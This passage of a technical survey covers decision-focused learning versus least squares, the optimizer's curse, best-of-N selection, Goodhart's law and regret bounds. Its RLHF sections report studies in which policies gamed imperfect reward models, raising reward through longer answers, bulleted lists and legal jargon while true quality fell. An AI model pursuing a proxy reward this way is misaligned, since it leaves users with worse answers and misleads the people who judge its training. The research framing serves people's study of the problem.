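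With 20 weeks of training data, this reduced total cost by about 62.5% compared with forecasting the mean. Some of the reduction may be due to errors in the mean forecasts. But staffing based on the actual average arrivals on the test days still cost more than the best staffing plan, so better forecasts of the mean could not have eliminated the whole difference.

Ordering the mean does less harm in large systems if demand becomes more predictable relative to its size. If the newsvendor's demand ranged from 10,000 to 10,100, ordering the mean would still cost 80 more than the best order, but 80 is small compared with the cost of 10,000 units.

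When no single forecast is enough, the planner needs a distribution, or at least a set of scenarios. The manager with two types of customer needs only two scenarios, but estimating how demand for many products varies together over many hours takes far more data. In the hospital simulation, a method that optimised over scenarios needed about 20 times as much training data as the corrected forecasts to reach the same cost.

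## Rare errors that optimisation seeks out, in learned rewards and world models

Most of the decisions discussed so far involved only a few options. When a system searches through thousands, one overrated option can determine the choice, even if the predictor is right about all the others.

Suppose a planner must pick one of 1,000 options whose true values range evenly from 0 to 10. One predictor gets 999 of them right but rates the option worth 0 at 20, so its MSE is $20^2/1{,}000 = 0.4$. The planner picks that option and has a regret of 10. Another predictor overrates every option by 1, so its MSE is 1. A planner using it still picks the best option and has no regret, because adding the same error to every option doesn't change their ranking.

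MSE gives each option's squared error a weight of 1/1,000, but the planner's result depends entirely on the one option that looks best. A worthless option ranks first if the predictor overrates it by more than 10. An error of that size adds only about 0.1 to the MSE, or about 0.0001 with a million options.

Underestimates are much less dangerous. If the predictor underrated the best option by 20 and got the rest right, its MSE would again be 0.4, but the planner would take the second-best option and lose only 0.01.

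A low enough MSE does rule out a large regret, but the threshold shrinks as the number of options grows. For the planner to lose $r$, the overestimate of the chosen option and the underestimate of the best one must add up to at least $r$. With $K$ options, this gives

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{2K \cdot \text{MSE}}.$$

Guaranteeing a regret below 1 with 1,000 options would require an MSE below 0.0005. An analyst who tests 50 of the options at random has a 95% chance of missing the one error, but testing the top-rated option would reveal it.

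### The optimizer's curse

Selection also favours overestimates when the errors are ordinary noise and every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which named this effect, shows that when a planner takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate, that option is worth less on average than its estimate.

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, so a planner that picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. Its regret is still 0, because no other option was better.

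Disappointment and regret are related, though. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value, and let $i^*$ be the chosen option and $b$ the best one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] = \big(\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] - \mu_b\big) + \big(\mu_b - \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}]\big).$$

The left side is the expected disappointment, and the last bracket is the expected regret. The first bracket cannot be negative, because the chosen estimate is at least as high as $V_b$, whose average is $\mu_b$. So with unbiased estimates, a planner's expected disappointment is at least as large as its expected regret.

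Disappointment and regret can behave very differently as the options move apart. The table describes three options whose true values are a fixed gap apart, with the same noise as before. The disappointment figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced figures that a simulation error had made too low. The regret figures follow from the same assumptions.

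| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, so that no choice can be wrong. Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a planner who repeatedly chooses between two options and adds up the estimated payoffs of those chosen. The total will be too high on average, even if each choice is the best that the evidence allows.

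An inflated total matters when someone uses it to judge whether to adopt a new way of deciding. Researchers often estimate a model from data, use it to choose actions, and then use the same model to calculate how much those actions would gain. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over ten years, and all but two evaluated their policies this way.

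The curse can also cause regret when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the planner with three worthless options could instead take a certain payoff of 0.5. About 67% of the time, at least one of the three noisy estimates exceeds 0.5, and the planner gives up the certain payoff for a worthless option.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods before comparing them. Suppose the true values of options with noisy estimates are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise. The mean value of an option given its estimate is then half the estimate, so an estimate of 0.85 becomes 0.425 and the planner takes the certain 0.5.

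Replacing each estimate with the option's true conditional mean removes the bias, however many options there are. If $m_i$ is the average value of option $i$ given the data, and the planner picks $i^*$ from the same data, then the average value of the chosen option given the data is exactly $m_{i^*}$. When all the estimates are equally noisy and every option has the same prior, this adjustment keeps the options in the same order, so it removes the disappointment without changing the decision. The adjustment depends on having the right prior, so it would not have corrected the error of 20 unless the analyst knew that the predictor sometimes makes errors of that kind.

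### When a new policy leaves the old data

Past data also cover some situations much less than others. Suppose drivers have almost always avoided a mountain road in icy weather, so that only one trip record in 10,000 describes an icy crossing. A predictor that badly underestimates the time for an icy crossing can still have a low MSE across all the records. A planner who relies on it may send vehicles over the road every icy day, which makes the error common.

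A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The new policy relies on data that the old policy produced. If the new policy makes a situation 10,000 times as frequent, the squared error in that situation counts 10,000 times as much.

The problem arises when developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. The reward model is a predictor, and the language model is a policy that determines how likely each response is.

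A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the language model unchanged. It draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. The 1,000 options show what can go wrong. Suppose the planner draws $N$ of them at random, without repeats, and takes the one that the nearly exact predictor rates highest:

| Options drawn | Chance of drawing the overrated one | Average predicted value | Average true value |
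|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| 500 | 50% | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 20.0 | 0 |

Predicted value rises throughout, but true value peaks at about 30 draws. After that, another draw does little to improve the best option that isn't overrated, and it makes the sample more likely to include the overrated one. The predictor and its MSE are the same in every row.

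### What a low squared error guarantees

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how the regret of best-of-N depends on the reward model's squared error. Their measure of that error is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat{r}(y) - r^*(y))^2\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original language model, $\hat{r}$ the predicted reward and $r^*$ the true one. The average is over responses that the original model would ordinarily give. They measure regret against any chosen target policy $\pi^*$, such as one that always gives excellent responses.

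The other ingredient is coverage,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which is large when the target policy relies on responses that the original model rarely gives. For a planner who draws options at random but wants the single best of 1,000, $C$ is 1,000.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $N$ is at least a constant times $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, the theorem bounds regret, up to a constant factor, by

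$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

With more draws, the first term falls because a good response becomes more likely, while the second rises because the draws also reach rarer responses, whose individual errors can differ greatly from the average error. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.4$, the second term is 20, the size of the one error in the example.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any $N$, there are problems in which the regret of best-of-N grows like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so a tighter analysis could not remove the second term. No method of choosing a response can avoid the dependence on coverage either, because for each one there are problems with a regret of at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. A small squared error therefore limits regret only if the original model gives good responses often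 enough.

Where coverage is adequate, a cautious method can come within a constant factor of that limit. Huang and colleagues propose one called inference-time pessimism. It multiplies each response's original probability by

$$\max\left\{0, \frac{\hat{r}(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\beta$ controls the caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very high predicted reward can make a response more likely, but only by a limited factor, so a very rare response stays rare. With $\beta = 0.3$ and many draws, the overrated option among the 1,000 has about a 4% chance of selection, and the average true value is about 8.8. That is less than the 9.4 from the best choice of $N$, but it does not collapse if the planner draws too many options.

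In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the pessimistic method did not show the same decline. A later paper, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), qualifies the criticism of best-of-N by proving that best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if regret is based on win rate, meaning how often one response beats another, instead of average reward.

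The harm from extra selection also depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when large errors are common enough, pushing the measure higher can make the true outcome worse, not just fail to improve it. If value and error are instead both normal with equal variance, an option that scores 4 above average can be expected to be 2 above average in value, and a higher score still means a better option. In the 1,000-option example, by contrast, the highest score belongs to a worthless option.

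Training a language model reaches rare errors more slowly than a large best-of-N search does. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual family of training methods. In their simplest setting, the score that determines a response's probability changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat{r}(y) - \bar{r}\big),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the current average predicted reward. A response with a probability of one in a million therefore has almost no effect at first, even if the reward model greatly overrates it. Shang and colleagues prove that errors confined to sufficiently improbable responses barely change the trained policy over a fixed training time. But the probability that counts as sufficiently low shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the result gives little protection in long runs.

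### World models and objective mismatch

A world model, or dynamics model, predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. In model-based reinforcement learning, a controller uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions and acts on the one with the highest predicted reward. An error that makes a bad sequence look good can therefore lead the controller to choose that sequence.

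In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between accurate prediction and good control. They studied two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. Most of their models learned by maximising the likelihood of the observed next states. This is the same as minimising squared error if the errors are normal with a fixed variance, but these models also estimated the variance.

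The researchers compared likelihood with reward across 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the half cheetah. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but data covering the whole range of states showed no clear trend. A model can predict well in thousands of situations that a good controller never encounters and still be wrong in the few that the controller does encounter.

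They also tried to make a model worse for control without making it less accurate. They started with a cart model whose controller earned a reward of 176. An automated search then adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to minimise the reward, with a heavy penalty if the likelihood fell. Reward dropped to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. The controller's planned actions were similar under both models except around one moment in the run.

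This second result is a deliberately constructed example, so it proves that such models exist but doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them. The comparison of 3,400 trained models is better evidence of what happens in practice, although both tasks were simple simulations and the study used only one family of control methods.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best path through the task. This improved control when data were scarce. But controllers did worse when all the data lay very close to that path, because the model was not robust to small deviations from it. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance, which would usually make the controller unnecessary.

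Repeated data collection corrects some errors, because when a controller tries an overrated action, the disappointing result becomes training data. But the controller may never try an underrated action, so that error can persist. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable in a single unchanging task, where the model needs to be accurate only in the situations the policy visits. The mismatch becomes serious when the environment changes and the policy has to visit other situations. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed several families of remedies and still considered the best way to train a world model an open question.

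### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by ranking accuracy, which is how often it gives the highest score to the response that people preferred or that is known to be correct. Unlike squared error, ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. But both are averages over a fixed set of cases, and both can miss an error that a search would find.

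The strongest evidence that more accurate reward models make better choices comes from best-of-N sampling. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested 113 reward models on 1,865 prompts, then used each model to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. A model's test score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its picks. But with only 16 responses to choose from, a reward model's rarest errors would seldom have affected its pick.

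Accuracy was less predictive of performance when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for RLHF. The lowest-scoring models led to worse policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models also produced poor policies because they had been built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts.

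The choice of test set can matter as much as the reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

Two studies from 2026 provide the strongest evidence on the other side. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They measured each policy's improvement with a separate reward model, which they treated as the true reward. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the policies' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then changed the accuracy score to ignore mistakes that their theory predicts are harmless. This usually raised the correlation,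 but not above 0.4.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The reward models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each one to train a separate copy of the same language model. Predicted reward rose steadily in both runs, but one copy kept improving while the other got much worse at general tasks, science, coding and following instructions.

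The reward model behind the failed run often reached the right answer for a bad reason. In one illustration, a judge compares replies to someone whose presentation went badly. It correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such judgments can raise its reward by adding lists instead of sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of this reward model's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other reward model.

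Across all the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter score that required both the right verdict and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The study covered only a handful of reward models, including ones that Lai and colleagues had trained to give sound reasons. The models' accuracies were also close together, between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, which makes a weak correlation more likely. Malik and colleagues had a much wider range of models, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

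*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a similar weakness in reward models of different sizes. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, produced the policy that scored best on a test of general conversation. Policies trained with the smallest, which had 7 billion, tended to raise their reward by making responses longer. A reward model with higher benchmark accuracy did not always produce a better policy, and the paper concluded that how easily the model could be exploited in such ways mattered more.

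Accurate reward models can also fail for reasons other than overrated responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. If it gives nearly the same reward to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, training has very little signal. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the predicted rewards.

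One experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and a simulated true reward. One reward model had perfect accuracy but gave different responses similar scores. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with models that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the training data, policy improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

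Less accurate models have this advantage mainly in short training runs. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

Some errors in a reward model can speed up the policy's improvement even though they increase the model's squared error. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre response than the best one. Shang and colleagues show that training on the true rewards can make the policy settle on the mediocre response for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly rates that response at −1, training moves directly towards the best one.

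### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The more familiar version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes this version to Strathern in 1997.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define the effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. They distinguish four ways this can happen:

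| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score | Picking the highest of several noisy estimates |
| Extremal | Selection leads to unusual cases, where the old relationship no longer holds | Relying on a wind gauge in winds stronger than it can measure |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes the relationship | Building so many windmills that they slow the wind |
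| Adversarial | Other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals | Releasing rats to breed when the government pays for rat tails |

The rat example comes from colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for each tail as evidence of a dead rat. Catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed more.

The optimizer's curse is regressional, but the rare errors of reward models and world models are mostly extremal, because a strong search or a new policy leads to cases that the training data barely covered. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that Bayesian adjustment can deal with regressional errors, but that extremal ones are harder to anticipate because behaviour may change sharply with little warning. The nearly exact predictor's error of 20 is hard to anticipate in this way, since its other 999 ratings give no sign of it.

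In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 of its answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

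Causal and adversarial failures require someone to change the system or respond to the measure. Neither happens in the 1,000-option example, where the values and ratings stay fixed. If the owner of the worthless option had raised its rating to win the planner's business, the failure would have been adversarial.

The mechanisms in earlier sections can cause bad decisions without this kind of optimisation pressure. A driver with only two roads to compare can choose the wrong one because of a near-tie or a badly placed least-squares line, and the newsvendor who orders mean demand orders the wrong quantity even with an exact forecast of the mean.

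The term "Goodhart's law" would no longer identify the cause if it covered all of these cases. Some people would apply it to them all, since in each a modeller optimises squared error and gets poor decisions. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that even regressional errors seem to fall outside what the original law described.

An analyst can tell the mechanisms apart by limiting the search while leaving the predictor unchanged. If the planner with 1,000 options considers only 30 of them, chosen at random, the average true value of the option it picks rises from 0 to 9.4. Limiting the search would not help the newsvendor.

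## When lower squared error does lead to better decisions

When costs are linear, regret cannot be large if the prediction error is small enough. With the right model and enough data, least squares also tends to produce better decisions than training directly for decision quality.

### A limit on regret

Suppose the true costs are $c$ and a planner acts on the prediction $\hat{c}$. Let $\hat{w}$ be the decision the planner takes and $w^*$ the best decision in hindsight. Since $\hat{w}$ has the lowest predicted cost, $\hat{c} \cdot (\hat{w} - w^*)$ is zero or negative, and subtracting it from the regret cannot lower the total:

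$$\text{regret} = c \cdot (\hat{w} - w^*) \le (c - \hat{c}) \cdot (\hat{w} - w^*) \le \|\hat{c} - c\|\,\|\hat{w} - w^*\| \le D\,\|\hat{c} - c\|.$$

The second inequality holds by Cauchy–Schwarz, since the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. $D$ is the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two feasible decisions.

For two parallel routes, the decisions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so $D = \sqrt{2}$. Predictor A has a squared error of 1.25, so its regret is at most $\sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.6$ minutes, and its actual regret is 1 minute. Predictor B has a squared error of 500, so its limit is about 32 minutes, but its actual regret is 0. A lower squared error therefore lowers the limit on regret, but it doesn't determine which of two predictors has the lower regret.

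The same argument works for averages, with the conditional mean in place of the true costs:

$$R(f) - R^* \le D\,\mathbb{E}\|f(x) - \mu(x)\| \le D\sqrt{\text{MSE}(f) - \text{MSE}(\mu)}.$$

The quantity under the root is the excess squared error, the part of the MSE that is not noise. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan (2020), in *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes*, prove this bound and show that it still holds if the cost includes a known convex term, such as a penalty for risk. Because the excess squared error is a sum over the individual costs, a company can train a separate model for each road, and reducing any model's excess error tightens the bound. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan call this counter-intuitive, since a small change in a single cost can change the whole decision.

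In the 5-by-5 grid, every route has eight segments. Two routes that share no segments differ in 16 entries, so $D = 4$. Suppose the errors on the 40 segments are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 minutes. The excess squared error is then 0.4, and the bound is $4\sqrt{0.4} \approx 2.5$ minutes. Only 16 of the 40 directions of error can affect the choice, and counting only those lowers the bound to $4\sqrt{0.16} = 1.6$ minutes.

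The bound is often much higher than the actual regret. In the earlier example, a number $X$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a planner sees a prediction of it and picks $w$ from the same range to minimise $Xw$. Since $D = 2$, a prediction that is always 0.1 too low has an average regret of at most 0.2. The actual average was 0.005, because $X$ was rarely close enough to zero for the error to change the planner's choice. If $X$ were always just below 0.1, though, the prediction would have the wrong sign every time, and the average regret would be almost 0.2. A tighter bound therefore needs some assumption about how often the options are nearly tied.

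### Consistency and calibration

With linear costs, a predictor's excess regret depends on the costs only through their conditional mean, which least squares estimates. If the model class contains that mean, the fitted predictor's excess squared error goes to zero under standard conditions as data accumulate, and by the bound, so does its excess regret. Otherwise, the excess squared error and the bound both level off above zero.

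Regret is hard to minimise directly, because it is flat inside each cone and jumps at the boundaries. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate loss, a loss that is easier to minimise, and ask whether success on the surrogate carries over to regret. Squared error is one such surrogate. Two properties describe how well a surrogate does this job:

- A surrogate is Fisher consistent if, for every value of the features, any prediction that minimises its expected value also minimises expected regret.
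- It is calibrated if coming close is good enough. For every tolerance $\epsilon$ there must be some $\delta > 0$ such that a prediction within $\delta$ of the lowest expected surrogate loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest expected regret.

Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan prove that the two properties are equivalent for convex losses under mild conditions. This is useful because consistency is much easier to check.

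Squared error is consistent for every distribution with a finite variance, but other common losses, such as absolute error, are not. Suppose route 1 always takes 10 minutes, while route 2 takes 8 minutes on 60% of days and 18 minutes on the rest. Route 2 averages 12 minutes, so route 1 is better. But the forecast for route 2 with the lowest expected absolute error is its median, 8 minutes, so a driver who relies on that forecast takes route 2 and loses an average of 2 minutes a day.

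SPO+, which is also a surrogate for regret, fails on the same example even though it uses the feasible set. With two options, the prediction that minimises expected SPO+ loss leads to choosing the option with the lower cost on most days, not the one with the lower average cost. SPO+ is consistent if the costs are distributed symmetrically around their mean and can take any value.

The difference also appeared in a simulation by Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan, where each case had to be assigned to one of four classes. When no class has a probability above one half, the predictions that minimise expected SPO+ loss give every class the same score, so they don't identify the most likely one. Over 100 runs, linear predictors trained on squared error did noticeably better than those trained with SPO+, although the true probabilities were not linear in the features.

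Calibration can also be quantitative. By the bound, an excess squared error below $\epsilon^2/D^2$ guarantees an excess regret below $\epsilon$, whatever the distribution, so halving the guaranteed regret requires a quarter of the excess squared error. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, worked out the corresponding figures for SPO+:

| Loss | Shape of the feasible set | Excess loss that guarantees excess regret below $\epsilon$ | Guaranteed excess regret with $n$ training cases |
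|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Any bounded set | $\epsilon^2/D^2$ | Order $n^{-1/2}$ |
| SPO+ | Flat sides, as in route planning | Order $\epsilon^2$ | Order $n^{-1/4}$ |
| SPO+ | Smoothly curved | Order $\epsilon$ | Order $n^{-1/2}$ |

The figures in the last column assume that the model class contains the conditional mean. Excess squared error then falls like $1/n$, so its square root falls like $n^{-1/2}$. Under the general guarantee for SPO+ loss, the excess falls like $n^{-1/2}$, so its square root falls like $n^{-1/4}$.

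The SPO+ results also need assumptions about the costs. For flat-sided sets, the costs must be symmetric around their mean, with a density no lower than a fixed fraction of a normal density. Liu and Grigas construct costs that violate the second condition, for which a prediction has almost the lowest possible SPO+ loss but substantial excess regret. The SPO+ results are upper limits, so SPO+ may learn faster on flat-sided sets than they suggest.

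In one family of problems, least squares is the right choice even when the model is wrong. Suppose an investor has a known quadratic penalty for risk and a fixed budget, and can hold negative amounts of any asset. Regret is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\,e \cdot Pe$, as in the earlier example with a quadratic cost term. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan prove that among linear predictors, the least-squares one also minimises expected regret. This is because fitting each return by least squares on the same features gives the best linear prediction of every combination of returns, including those that matter to the investor. The proof does not apply if the investor cannot hold negative amounts. Least squares and SPO+ still had about the same regret in a test with that restriction on 10 to 30 stocks from the S&P 500 index.

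### How fast regret falls with more data

A guarantee of order $n^{-1/2}$ allows for the worst about close calls. Hu and colleagues replace that worst case with a margin condition. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap in expected cost between the best decision and the next best corner of the feasible set. The margin condition holds with exponent $\alpha$ if, for some constant $\kappa$,

$$P\big(0 < \Delta(x) \le \delta\big) \le (\kappa\delta)^\alpha \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0.$$

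The condition places no restriction on the gaps when $\alpha = 0$. When $\alpha = 1$, the share of cases with a gap below $\delta$ is at most proportional to $\delta$, which is typical when the features have a bounded density and the expected costs change steadily with them. If every gap is larger than some fixed positive amount, the condition holds for every $\alpha$.

Hu and colleagues compare two-stage training with direct minimisation, which picks the predictor whose decisions have the lowest average cost on the training data. Both methods use the same model class, which contains the true function. Apart from logarithmic factors, the excess regret of two-stage training falls at least as fast as $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$. For direct minimisation, the guaranteed rate is $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$.

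| $\alpha$ | Two-stage training | Direct minimisation | Extra data to cut regret tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times for both |
| 1 | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | 10 times against 32 times |
| 2 | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ | 5 times against 22 times |

The rate for two-stage training follows from the same reasoning as the quadratic law. With $n$ training cases, the predictions are off by about $n^{-1/2}$. The share of cases with a gap that small is about $n^{-\alpha/2}$, and a wrong choice in one of them loses about $n^{-1/2}$, so the average loss from wrong choices is about $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$.

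Direct minimisation compares decision rules by their average decision loss in noisy data. A rule that is wrong wherever the gap is below $\delta$ is wrong in a share $\delta^\alpha$ of cases, so its excess regret is about $\delta^{1+\alpha}$. Only those cases distinguish it from the best rule, so the noise in the comparison is about $\sqrt{\delta^\alpha/n}$. The excess regret exceeds this noise only when $\delta$ is larger than about $n^{-1/(2+\alpha)}$. Rules with a smaller $\delta$ look as good as the best one, and their excess regret can be as high as $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$.

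The theorem for two-stage training requires predictions to be accurate at almost every value of the features, not only on average. Hu and colleagues show that well-specified linear models and decision trees generally meet this condition. Flexible regression methods can also learn quickly if the true relationship is smooth. With $\alpha = 1$ and a relationship that has two derivatives, excess regret falls like $n^{-0.8}$ with one feature but only like $n^{-0.29}$ with ten.

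### What direct minimisation throws away

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a noisy version of the problem of choosing $w$ between −1 and 1. The feature $X$ is uniformly distributed over the same range, and the cost $Y$ is $X$ plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The analyst knows that the slope is 1 but not the intercept, so the model class consists of the predictors $x - \theta$. The true value of $\theta$ is 0, and any other value moves the tie from $x = 0$ to $x = \theta$ and causes an excess regret of $\theta^2/2$.

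The least-squares estimate of $\theta$ is the average of $X$ minus the average of $Y$. Its variance is $\sigma^2/n$, so the average excess regret is exactly $\sigma^2/(2n)$. Direct minimisation has no such formula, so its average excess regret was estimated by simulation, with $\sigma = 1$ and 500 runs at each of a range of sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On logarithmic axes, the slope of average excess regret against sample size was −1.02 for two-stage training (−1 in theory) and −0.669 for direct minimisation (−2/3 in theory).

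An observation far from the tie still carries information about $\theta$. For example, an $x$ of 0.9 with a cost of 0.7 suggests a $\theta$ of about 0.2. Least squares averages such evidence over all the data. Direct minimisation chooses between $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 0.1$ using only the observations with $x$ between 0 and 0.1, about 5% of the data, because the rest have the same decision, and so the same cost, under both values. It cannot distinguish two values of $\theta$ that lie between the same pair of neighbouring observations, because they lead to identical decisions on all the training data.

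Without noise, least squares finds $\theta$ exactly from a single observation, so it has no excess regret. Direct minimisation can only narrow $\theta$ down to the interval between two neighbouring observations, which leaves an excess regret of order $1/n^2$.

Hu and colleagues also prove that no method using only a class of decision rules that contains the best one can beat the rate for direct minimisation on every problem. Two-stage training can beat it because it also uses the assumed form of the costs, here the slope of 1. If that assumption is wrong, the distant observations move the tie to the wrong place, as they did when a straight line had to fit a curve.

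### Nonlinear costs

With nonlinear costs, a two-stage method usually has to estimate a distribution instead of a mean. The two-stage method in Elmachtoub and colleagues' 2023 comparison fits a family of distributions by maximum likelihood, then takes the decision with the lowest expected cost under the fitted distribution. Maximum likelihood is not always the same as least squares, so their result supports estimating first and optimising afterwards, but not squared error in particular.

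They compare this with decision-focused training, which picks the distribution in the family whose decisions would have had the lowest loss on the training data. If the family contains the true distribution, excess regret falls like $1/n$ under both methods. But with enough data, two-stage training is better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Its excess regret is no more likely than that of decision-focused training to exceed any given amount, so its average excess regret is no higher either. If the family doesn't contain the true distribution, decision-focused training is better in the same sense.

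The newsvendor, who loses 9 on each missed sale and 1 on each unsold unit, illustrates both results. Suppose demand is exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 units. The best order is the 90% quantile, which for any exponential distribution is about 2.3 times the mean, or 115 units here. The two-stage seller multiplies average past demand by 2.3, while a seller who trains on decisions orders the 90% quantile of past demand. For large $n$, the average excess regret is about $133/n$ for the two-stage seller and $225/n$ for the other. The second seller's order is more variable because it depends mainly on the few days with the highest demand, while the two-stage seller's estimate uses the size of demand on every day.

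Now suppose demand is spread evenly from 0 to 100, but both sellers still assume an exponential distribution. The mean is again 50, so the two-stage seller orders about 115 units, more than customers ever demand, and has an excess regret of 20 that more data will not reduce. The seller who trains on decisions approaches the best order, 90 units.

Two-stage training does better when the model family is correct because, for smooth problems, excess regret is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in the estimated parameters. Maximum likelihood makes these errors as small as possible in large samples, by the Cramér–Rao bound.

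### Models that are only slightly wrong

Almost every model is wrong to some degree, and in the 2023 result even a tiny misspecification reverses the order. Elmachtoub and colleagues criticise that result as "discontinuous" in their 2025 follow-up, which splits excess regret into three parts:

$$\text{excess regret} \approx a + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{d}{n}.$$

The constant $a$ is what remains with unlimited data. Decision-focused training has the lowest $a$ that the model class allows, while two-stage training may have a higher one.

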